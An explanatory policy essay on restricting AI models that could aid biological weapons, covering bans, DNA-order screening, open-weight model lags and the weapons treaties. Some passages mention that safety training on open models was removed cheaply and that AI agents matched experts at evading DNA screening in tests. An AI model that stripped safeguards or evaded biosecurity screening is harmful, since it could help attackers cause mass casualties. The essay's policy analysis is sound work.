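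Opinion is most divided over the two bans. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should prepare to act if capabilities grew. Toh and Jain think the most capable models should already be unavailable for download, and that nobody should build a system above a set ceiling. The Sanders-Casar bill sets a far lower threshold and would make illegal any system with any capacity to "uplift" weapon design.

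### The case for strictness

Most regulation improves through failure, as when engineers study a plane crash and make the next plane safer. But an engineered virus that spread around the world could kill millions of people before anyone learned from it, and it might keep circulating afterwards.

Because a single failure could cause a disaster, the risk grows with the number of developers. Suppose 20 companies can each build a dangerous model, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of releasing it carelessly or losing it to thieves. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent a year. Voluntary promises are a poor answer because the least careful company, which could cause the disaster even if all the others were perfectly careful, is also the least likely to make or keep them.

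A government also cannot recall a dangerous model once its weights are published, whereas it can lift a restriction on a model that turns out to be harmless. This is a good reason to wait when better evidence is coming, for example from a laboratory trial. It is a weaker reason for an indefinite ban, because the effects of delay can be irreversible too, as when patients die before a medicine that is five years late reaches them.

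Governments already treat some weapons as unacceptable whatever their benefits. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of "red lines" for AI partly to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, which prohibit these weapons instead of trying to manage their dangers. On this view, a government that refuses to own biological weapons, whatever their military value, should not consider commercial value when deciding whether to allow an AI system that helps others make them.

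The analogy is limited because these treaties prohibit weapons, and those on biological and chemical weapons restrict materials according to their purpose, so a vaccine factory remains legal. The smallpox virus is a closer precedent for controlling something with peaceful uses. Since doctors eradicated the disease, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have had international approval to keep the virus. Hardly anyone else needed it, so the rule burdened few people. An equally strict rule on capable AI models would heavily burden their millions of legitimate users.

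### Ten million deaths and a small probability

Suppose a measure lowers the yearly chance of an event that would kill 10 million people by 1 in 10,000. The expected saving is:

*10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000 deaths a year*

That is a large benefit for such a small change in probability. Suppose also that a government will spend up to $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is roughly the scale American regulators use. The measure is then worth up to $10 billion a year. The figure changes in proportion to the assumed probability:

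| Cut in the yearly chance | Expected deaths prevented per year | Highest cost worth paying per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | $100 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | $100 million |

The top row could justify a very disruptive ban, while the bottom row would barely justify a modest inspection system. Experience cannot show which row is right. If the yearly chance of such an event is 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing one within a decade is about 0.1 per cent. If the yearly chance is twice as high, the chance within a decade is about 0.2 per cent, so ten years without an event are almost equally likely in both cases.

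Expert estimates do not settle the question. Righetti's central estimate is that a future system that coaches attackers well would cause about 12,000 extra deaths a year. That is slightly above the top row, but his range includes almost no increase. Jackson and colleagues add that research on catastrophic AI risk is still mostly qualitative, and that specialists disagree about both how a disaster would unfold and how likely it is. They find such research hard to use for setting thresholds or comparing policies.

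An uncertain danger can still be serious. An official who thinks the top and bottom rows equally likely should expect the measure to save about 5,000 lives a year, because the top row's figure is so much larger. An official who gives the top row only a 1 per cent chance should expect about 110, and both may have read the same studies. Much of the disagreement about prohibition is over how much weight to give a frightening estimate that nobody can confirm or refute.

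The harm from a ban is just as hard to measure. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease. If a ban slowed medical progress enough to raise that number by 1 in 60,000, the extra deaths would cancel out a saving of 1,000 lives. This is a reason to prefer measures that reduce the danger without delaying much research, but it does not settle whether a ban is justified.

### Vaccines, public knowledge and concentrated power

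The most obvious objection to a ban is that the same knowledge is useful in medicine. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. Some of this knowledge also protects people against biological attack. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics, medical countermeasures and tracing the source of an outbreak. A country that banned AI models with this knowledge would lose these defences against both biological attacks and natural epidemics.

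This objection is strong against a ban but much weaker against a well-run system of vetted access, which could let a vaccine laboratory keep working while anonymous users lost the most sensitive functions. Anthropic already withholds protein design and other research biology from general users of its most capable model, according to Owens. But students, start-ups and small laboratories in poor countries may struggle to prove their credentials, which a large university can do easily.

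Opponents also argue that much of the dangerous knowledge is already public. *my best 11,600-word guess*, a history of biological weapons on the Effective Altruism Forum, partly supports this. It describes an American militia in the 1990s and an Islamic State sympathiser in Cologne in 2018, who each made a poison without AI by using publicly available instructions. Police stopped both plots. In 1984 a cult in Oregon whose members had little expertise poisoned 751 people with a common food-borne bacterium.

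Yet these were crude weapons that could not start an epidemic. AI can also do more than supply public facts. It can explain them, correct mistakes and adapt advice to the equipment at hand. In computer-based studies, novices with AI have done far better than people with the internet alone, so public information may not be equally useful to everyone. The objection is strongest against rules that would penalize the repetition of textbook information by a model. California's SB 53 already excludes such information.

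Licensing might also concentrate power in a few companies and governments. Rich companies can more easily afford lawyers, testers and secure data centres, and established firms might welcome rules that keep out their rivals. Toh and Jain, who want strict control of the most capable models, acknowledge that open weights reduce dependence on a few suppliers and let people adapt AI to neglected languages. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds its own speech models for a language with no commercial market.

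A legislature can limit the damage to competition by requiring licences only for the most capable systems, which few companies can afford to build. Small speech models and farming tools would then need no licence. Narrowing the requirement does less to limit the power of the state. An official who can refuse a licence can favour friends and punish critics. The June directive applied to a company that was already in dispute with the government over military use, and other developers could reasonably wonder whether the two matters were connected. Published criteria and appeals to a court would help, but the criteria would have to be much clearer than "significant" help with a weapon.

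### Screening DNA orders

A government can also control the materials needed to make a weapon instead of restricting the AI model. For example, many biologists order synthetic DNA from specialist companies. These companies can screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. If an order looks suspicious, the company can ask questions, refuse the order or inform the authorities.

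Screening DNA orders has a great advantage over controls on AI because it works whichever model an attacker used, including a foreign or modified one. In the earlier invented four-stage example, AI that doubled the chance of success at every stage raised the overall chance from 0.001 to 0.016. If screening then cut the chance of obtaining supplies from 0.2 to 0.02, the overall chance would fall to 0.0016, close to the original 0.001. Screening also inconveniences far fewer people than a ban on chatbots would, since most chatbot users never order DNA.

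Past cases offer some support for monitoring materials. Police in Cologne found the plotter after a tip about an unusually large online purchase. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed many proposals for countering AI-enabled biological threats and prioritized checks before DNA synthesis and enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment.

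Screening has gaps that AI may widen. A fixed list contains only the organisms that someone thought to include. The think tank CSIS warns in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that such lists would not be enough if people could easily design new organisms. CSIS judged that this was considerably beyond the AI of the time but might be closer than it seems. Suppliers can respond by trying to predict what a sequence would do, not only what it resembles, though this is harder and will produce more false alarms. AI agents have also matched experts at evading screening in tests, so the screening software has to improve along with the models.

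A rule requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders must also cover the makers of machines that let laboratories produce their own DNA, and it has to apply abroad, or customers will order from countries without it. Screening does nothing about chemical or radiological weapons, which need controls on other materials, and little to stop a state that can make whatever it needs. These gaps are a reason to keep safeguards on AI models as well, but not to delay screening, which would be worth having even if AI turned out to give attackers no help.

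### Should the law punish only the use?

Some opponents of regulation say that the law should punish people who misuse a tool rather than restrict the tool itself. Governments treat kitchen knives this way, which makes sense because knives have many harmless uses, one person with a knife can do only limited damage, and the police can usually find the culprit. The threat of prison deters many potential attackers, and everyone else can use knives without a permit.

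The same reasoning fails for the worst weapons. Someone who expects to die in an attack does not fear prison, and no sentence makes up for millions of deaths. Governments therefore restrict explosives, plutonium and dangerous pathogens before anyone has misused them. They also punish preparation, because the aim is to prevent the harm. Anyone who accepts these laws accepts that the state may sometimes restrict tools. Whether it should restrict an AI model depends on whether the model is more like a knife or more like plutonium.

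For most users and purposes, AI is much more like a knife, or perhaps a library, than like plutonium. Plutonium has few buyers and almost every sale deserves attention, but a model that might help a poisoner also helps people with ordinary tasks such as correcting homework. This favours rules on the dangerous function over rules on the whole system. A developer that still controls its model can block a narrow set of biological requests and leave everything else available.

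Governments could also punish careless suppliers. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September 2026 that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Under a duty of care, the law can require better precautions as companies learn what works. But damages deter a company only up to the value of its assets. At $10 million a death, damages for an event that killed 10 million people would be $100 trillion, close to the world's yearly economic output. No company could pay that, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot replace checks made before any harm occurs.

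### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models complicate all of these arguments, because developers give up control of a model when they release it. The effect of restricting closed models depends on how soon open models can match them.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far the best open models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached their scores on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The lag is probably longer if unreleased models are counted, since companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

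Other measurements give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from the start of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can tailor training to public questions, so the private tests may better show how models handle unfamiliar work.

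In cybersecurity, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. There is less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, only a few months behind two leading American models on cyber and biology tasks.

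All these lags are short compared with the time since Anthropic and OpenAI first took precautions against biological misuse, in mid-2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing centre, rated that model roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 in overall ability. If general ability is a good indicator of ability in biology, anyone can now download a model at least as capable as those that first prompted the precautions. No publicly known mass-casualty attack has followed, but the yearly probabilities in the table above are too small for one to be expected yet.

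### What safeguards are worth after release

Some open models refuse few sensitive requests even before anyone modifies them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The test did not measure accuracy, so some of the answers may have been useless. SaferAI gave the same model a number of dual-use biology tasks, and it refused none.

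Better refusals would not solve the problem. CAISI notes that users who run an open model themselves can get around any safeguards, however robust, and that its own results show only how easily people can misuse the model by asking. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a large open model with less than $200 worth of computing. A regulator who approves the original model therefore learns little about the altered copies that people will share afterwards.

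Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as Evo's developers did, offers more lasting protection than refusals, because the model has less dangerous knowledge for anyone to extract. Someone with the right data and expertise could still train the knowledge back in, so the method is better at stopping novices than well-funded teams. A regulator deciding whether to approve an open release would be safest assuming that someone will remove the refusals, and the model should pass its tests without them.

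### What one country can achieve

The best open model comes from China, and so do many of the most popular ones. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on the OpenRouter service in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight. If the United States had barred Amazon from releasing Ergo, an attacker could have downloaded the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. Such a ban would add little safety today and would leave users more dependent on foreign models, although it could add more safety if an American open model became the best.

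Washington could try to ban the Chinese models too. The Trump administration reportedly revived that idea in July 2026, mainly over cybersecurity. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, points out that such a ban would be almost impossible to enforce because the weights can be downloaded. A terrorist with a copy on a private computer would ignore a ban that law-abiding companies obeyed. By September, Mozilla reported, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". In November officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Disclosure might reduce businesses' reliance on the models, but it would not stop an attacker from getting them.

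Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that restricting one country's closed models achieves little once open models have caught up. This understates the value of restriction before then. If a restricted capability would add 1,000 expected deaths a year, withholding it from the public for the 93 days that Raschka measured would prevent about 250. The restriction would be worth more if governments used the time to improve DNA screening or stockpile treatments, and almost nothing if they did not.

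Chinese developers can also hold back by choice. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Trusted security partners tested the model in the meantime, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks may be enough to fix some software, but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in that time. A biological danger would require a much longer delay, and Z.ai would have little reason to accept one if its competitors released their weights anyway. The United States and China would both have to restrict a dangerous model to keep it from spreading for longer than the current lag.

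## What do the existing weapons treaties already forbid?

The treaties on biological and chemical weapons forbid every member government to make them, and the nuclear treaty forbids all but five of its members to make nuclear weapons, whether or not AI does part of the work. None of the three treaties mentions AI, and none forbids a model just because it could help someone make a weapon. The treaties bind governments rather than companies, so a company that sells such a model can break only its own government's laws. International inspectors check chemical plants and nuclear material, but nobody inspects for biological weapons, where worries about AI are greatest.

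### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies on security agreements. By 2025, 189 states had joined it.

In Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, the parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also renounce weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion because it forbids materials according to their purpose rather than by a fixed list. The convention therefore allows a laboratory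 to grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but forbids a government from keeping tonnes of anthrax for use in bombs.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers a virus that an AI model designed. There is little dispute about this. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI enabled biological threats* concludes that using AI does not affect whether the biological and chemical conventions apply, and *The INTENT Framework* (2025) makes the same point about automated laboratories and chatbots.

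An AI model's weights are neither a microbe nor a toxin. They might count as "equipment", but Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention covers only equipment designed to use the forbidden agents, such as a spray tank, and a general chatbot isn't designed for that. A model that an army trained solely to invent biological weapons would be a closer case, but the army would already be violating the ban on developing such weapons, whether or not the model counted as equipment.

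It is harder to say when development begins, because the convention does not mention research. A government might use AI to design a dangerous pathogen, never make it, and say it wanted to prepare a defence. If the real purpose was hostile, the design looks like the first step in developing a weapon. But outsiders would see only computer files and have to guess the purpose, much as Anthropic did with its five research cases.

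Article III forbids a government to transfer the forbidden items to "any recipient whatsoever". It also forbids a government to assist, encourage or induce "in any way" a state, a group of states or an international organisation to make or acquire them. "In any way" is broad enough to include advice from a scientist or an AI model. However, the ban on assistance does not list terrorist groups or individuals, and the ban on transfers covers only physical items. Read literally, Article III might not stop a government from giving terrorists a model that helps them make or acquire the forbidden items.

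The parties have tried to close this gap at their review conferences, held about every five years, by declaring that Article III covers recipients at the international, national and sub-national levels. Such declarations help interpret a treaty but do not change its text, and lawyers can disagree about how far they broaden its meaning.

Lawyers also dispute what a government must know or intend before its help becomes unlawful. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for aiding another's wrongdoing only if it knows the circumstances. Some lawyers think it must also intend to help. A government that published open weights with no particular recipient in mind would have a good defence on either view, but a much weaker one if it knew that a hostile weapons programme was waiting for the model.

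The convention reaches companies through Article IV, which requires each government to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition or retention of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere under its control. The list doesn't include assistance, so a government could argue that it has met its obligation by outlawing making the weapons, even if it has no law against advising someone who makes them.

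Article X, by contrast, gives parties a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), Richard Guthrie's series of reports from the negotiations, notes that some delegations think refusing export licences for peaceful technology is contrary to this article. Others stress how hard it is to control dual-use technology. A country whose scientists cannot use the best American biology models could make the same complaint under Article X.

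*Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), a paper for a biosecurity competition, argues that technology is outpacing the convention's definition of a biological weapon and leaving an "accountability vacuum". It proposes expanding the convention to cover threats that combine biology with cyberattacks. There is a vacuum, but it comes mostly from the weak duties on private suppliers and the lack of inspections, which a new definition would not fix. Changing the definition could even do harm, because a government might argue that whatever the amendment added had been legal before.

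### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and is stricter on almost every point that matters for AI. It too has a general-purpose criterion, under which a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The 40,000 molecules that a drug-discovery program proposed in 2022 would therefore be chemical weapons if someone made them to kill people, even though most were not on any list.

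The convention does have lists of chemicals, called schedules, but they mainly determine what companies must declare and what inspectors routinely check. The 2018 attack with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury was illegal even though the parties didn't add Novichok agents to the schedules until 2019. If AI helped someone invent a new agent, the ban would apply immediately, but inspectors might not know to look for it.

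Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids a government to help "anyone", in any way, to do what the convention prohibits, which clearly includes helping terrorists and lone attackers. It also prohibits military preparations to use chemical weapons, so an army that asked an AI model to plan a chemical attack would be in breach even before it used a weapon.

Governments must also pass criminal laws that forbid people and companies to do anything the convention forbids to states, and these laws must cover their citizens abroad. The convention forbids assistance, so a member with no law against private assistance is violating it. As with the biological weapons convention, an AI model is not itself a weapon, because the definition covers toxic chemicals, munitions and equipment made specifically for use with those munitions.

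### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* differs from the other treaties because it allows some members to keep their weapons. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These states are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

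Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help any other state make or acquire them in any way. The American government would breach this article if it gave such a state an AI model to help it design a bomb. But Article I binds only those five states. If Canada or South Korea supplied the model, no article would expressly forbid the design advice, although Article III restricts all members' exports of nuclear material and specialised equipment.

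Under Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and not to "seek or receive any assistance" in making them, so a member that received such help would be in breach. A government that asked a chatbot to help design a bomb would arguably be in breach even if the chatbot refused, because the article also forbids seeking help.

The NPT does not require governments to pass criminal laws and contains almost nothing about terrorists. Its negotiators in the 1960s were worried about more countries getting nuclear weapons.

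### Security Council Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council filled many of these gaps in April 2004 with *Resolution 1540*, which concerns "non-State actors", defined there as individuals or entities not acting under the lawful authority of a state. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose duties on every UN member, including those that never joined the treaties. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) points out that the resolution does not authorise force, so its effect depends largely on whether governments carry it out.

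The first paragraph of UN Security Council Resolution 1540 bars states from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Access to a model is surely a form of support. The second paragraph requires every state to "adopt and enforce" laws that forbid non-state actors from making or acquiring these weapons, and from assisting or financing such efforts. A country that lets its companies knowingly advise non-state actors on making these weapons would violate this paragraph, even if it complied with the letter of Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention.

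The third paragraph requires controls, including export controls, on "related materials". Despite the name, these include technology that could be used to design weapons, but only if a relevant treaty or international arrangement covers it or a country has put it on a national control list. Whether model weights count is therefore largely up to each government. The short-lived Biden export rule arguably brought the weights of the largest closed models within the definition. The duty to outlaw assistance applies whether or not a technology is on any list.

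The table shows how far each text reaches someone who helps with a weapon.

| Text | Whom a government may not assist | Must it outlaw private assistance? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | States, groups of states and international organisations; by later declarations, any recipient | Not expressly | No inspectors |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Anyone | Yes, through criminal law | Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |
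| Non-Proliferation Treaty | States without nuclear weapons; binds only the five nuclear-weapon states | No | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, mainly in states without nuclear weapons |
| Resolution 1540 | Non-state actors that seek these weapons | Yes | A Security Council committee that reviews governments' reports |

### A company that sells expert help

Suppose a company knowingly offers a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon, and the company's home country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention. A customer follows the model's advice for several weeks, but police arrest the customer before the weapon is finished.

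The company has not breached the convention, because only states are parties to it. Whether it has committed a crime depends on national law and on what "knowingly" means. Under a 1989 US law, anyone who knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation develop or acquire a biological weapon faces up to life in prison. Another federal law forbids teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, knowing that they intend to use it in a violent federal crime. General rules on accomplices could also apply.

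Prosecutors would have a strong case if the managers knew about this customer's plans and kept the account open, but a much weaker one if they knew only that some unknown customer might misuse the model, because these laws are aimed at people who know of a particular person's criminal purpose. The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI add as a precaution are evidence against any wish to assist. Legislators also wrote these laws with human teachers and suppliers in mind, and it is unsettled how courts would treat a model's automated answers.

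The customer is the easiest to prosecute, because attempting to make a biological weapon is a crime in any country that has properly implemented Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention.

The home government has probably not breached Article III. Under the law of state responsibility, a private company's conduct counts as the state's own only in special cases, such as when the state directed or controlled it. Merely allowing the sale is usually not enough. A breach of Article IV is easier to argue, because that article requires the government to "prevent" the development of biological weapons as well as prohibit it. Lawyers usually read duties of prevention as requiring reasonable efforts rather than success. The International Court of Justice read the duty to prevent genocide this way in 2007. What counts as reasonable effort towards an AI company is open to argument, and no treaty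 body has settled whether it includes testing models before release.

The clearest breach would be of Resolution 1540. A government would violate its second paragraph if it had no law against helping non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or if it had such a law but ignored a company it knew was giving that help. A government that tested its country's models, as some now do, would find it harder to claim ignorance.

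The answer would be different if the facts changed. If the government itself gave the model to another state's biological weapons programme, it would breach Article III. If it gave the model to a terrorist group, the resolution's first paragraph would apply, however Article III is interpreted. If the weapon were chemical, the chemical weapons treaty itself would require the home country to punish the company's assistance. If the company published open weights and never knew who downloaded them, it would be hard to show that anyone had breached the rules, although the model might help just as much.

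### Inspectors for chemicals and nuclear material

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified the destruction of some 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, finishing in 2023. Its inspectors also visit factories that handle listed chemicals. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in the other's territory, but no government did so in the convention's first 25 years.

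Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention did not stop every violation. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that its air force had used sarin and chlorine after joining. Still, the investigators could examine evidence and identify who was responsible, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable body.

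Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nuclear material in civilian facilities does not go into bombs. Article III of the NPT requires members without nuclear weapons to accept these checks on all their peaceful nuclear material. The inspectors count and measure the material, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. Before 1991, Iraq evaded the checks by hiding weapons work at sites it had not declared, so the agency later obtained wider powers in countries that agreed to them.

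Both systems track physical items. IAEA inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they have no mandate to examine a chatbot that explains nuclear physics. However, even someone with excellent advice needs nuclear material to build a bomb.

Biology offers fewer such obstacles. A small sample of a microbe can grow into a large amount, and the equipment is common. In an interview with the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil, *Embaixador brasileiro diz que consenso global é crucial* (2026), the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer pointed out that a brewery or a cheese factory could produce a biological weapon. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* adds that weapons work can look just like legitimate research and that a laboratory can clean up quickly. Governments also fear that inspectors would expose drug companies' commercial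 secrets, as Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its parties must consult one another under Article V and may complain to the Security Council under Article VI, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Russia made the first formal complaint in 2022, over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it for an investigation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) records that the United States has accused Russia and North Korea of violations, while Russia has accused the United States. No party has ever withdrawn from the convention, but without inspections, a party that violates it has little reason to leave.

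### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union committed the largest known violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, although it was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. Soon after signing in 1972, it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian enterprise that made medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, and many of them did civilian work. Its laboratories and factories also developed anthrax, plague and other diseases as weapons, alongside a separate military programme.

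In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a weapons accident, but it had no right to inspect the site, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

Defectors eventually exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989 and described its work. American and British experts visited four of the sites in 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, but their hosts denied everything. In 1992 Russia agreed to further exchanges of visits with the two countries, but these lapsed within a few years, and the visitors never got into the main military laboratories.

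This history supports both sides of the argument about inspections. Visits raised well-founded suspicions that satellites could not have, but they did not produce a confession or end the programme by themselves. The general-purpose criterion worked as law, since nobody could seriously argue that the Soviet programme was legal, but the convention had no way to check whether states were complying.

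### The protocol that failed in 2001

After the Cold War, the parties tried to add a system of checks. In 1995 they began negotiating a protocol, or supplementary treaty. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have visited some declared sites at random and investigated suspected violations.

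The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence secrets and confidential business information at risk. The US government also worried about pressure on its export controls. In December it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year without agreement.

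The American criticism had some merit. A government with a secret laboratory would not declare it, and inspectors visiting a vaccine plant might find nothing suspicious even if the plant could switch to making weapons. Supporters replied that even without certainty, the protocol was meant to make cheating harder and riskier, which would have mattered to an operation on the scale of Biopreparat. Many of Washington's allies agreed, but a protocol without the country with the largest biotechnology industry had little appeal, and other governments also objected to parts of the text.

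A few weeks after the July rejection, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists. Prior recounts that the letters infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. The protocol would probably not have stopped this attack, because it would have checked whether governments were cheating, not what individual employees were planning. Inspecting states would likewise do little to stop a lone attacker with a capable AI model.

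### President Trump's AI verification system

The United States resisted negotiations on verification for more than two decades after 2001. President Trump therefore surprised diplomats on 23 September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He linked the plan to the COVID-19 pandemic, which he said reckless experiments had caused.

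Details were scarce. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a disarmament specialist who had attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, notes that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. The White House published no plan. When the parties met in Geneva that December, the United States submitted no working paper on the idea and instead presented it at a lunchtime side event on the 15th.

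There the under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, said AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect and trace attacks, and improve the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification itself only at the end, without connecting it to AI. The Trench observes that most of these uses concerned carrying out the convention at home and preparing for attacks. The speakers also sidestepped audience questions about how to make AI reliable enough for verification and keep people's trust in it.

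Other experts have proposed more modest uses of AI. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests starting with the reports that parties exchange each year on their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. AI could translate them, find gaps, and compare them with scientific papers, patents, budgets and purchases. If a laboratory that used to publish often suddenly stopped, for instance, the system could flag the change for a human analyst to investigate. The findings would give parties a reason to ask questions under Article V but would not establish a violation. SIPRI's *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (2026) also examines AI for monitoring laboratory work and for sorting goods under export controls.

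Even this limited system would lack data. In 2025 only 113 of the 189 parties submitted annual reports, and 74 of those parties restricted access to theirs, which left 39 public reports. A system that relied on public information would draw more scrutiny to open countries than to secretive ones, and could wrongly make a government with many publications and detailed budgets look more suspicious than one that reveals nothing.

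False alarms are a further problem, because violations are rare. Suppose the world had 10,000 relevant laboratories, and 10 of them secretly worked on weapons. If an AI system flagged nine of the ten and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the rest, about 100 innocent laboratories would be flagged, and roughly 11 out of every 12 alarms would be false. Inspectors could identify the false alarms by visiting, but there are no inspectors, and an accused government could dismiss a correct alarm as another mistake.

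*How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* concludes that enforcement would need purpose-built systems that outsiders can audit and humans oversee. Control of the system would be contentious, because Russia and China would be unlikely to accept the judgement of a model that an American company built and ran. A country determined to cheat could also feed it false information. Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a voluntary one-year trial using public data and the existing reports. The trial would be cheap and could show whether the alarms are useful. However, AI cannot give anyone a right of entry that the parties have not granted.

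### The working group of December 2026

The parties agreed in 2022 to set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its seven topics include compliance and verification, scientific developments, and international cooperation. Delegates hoped to finish by the end of 2025, fifty years after the convention entered into force.

The group works by consensus, so any government can block a result. In December 2024 Russia halted a plan for a special conference that would have approved two new bodies, one to review science and technology and one to support cooperation. A year later the group again failed to finish, and Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that followed. The group then scheduled three more week-long sessions for 2026.

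Early in 2026, CBW Events reported a clear consensus that the next review conference should create a new group on compliance and verification, but delegates still argued over which measures it should consider. Their dispute reflects an older disagreement between governments that want a binding treaty with mandatory inspections and those that prefer measures each state can choose to join, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

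At the August session, negotiators moved closer to agreement on the science body, including how often it would report. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that transfer controls remained deeply contested, with some states seeking easier access to biological technology and others defending their right to refuse it. These are the opposing demands of Articles III and X. If the science body is created, it could give governments shared advice on what AI models can do in biology. Governments now get advice on this mostly from companies and national institutes.

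Meyer, who chairs the group, told Sputnik Brasil in September that 93 per cent of the text was "semi-approved", but under the consensus rule a dispute over the remaining 7 per cent can still block the whole report. He also said that dialogue had been easier during the Cold War.

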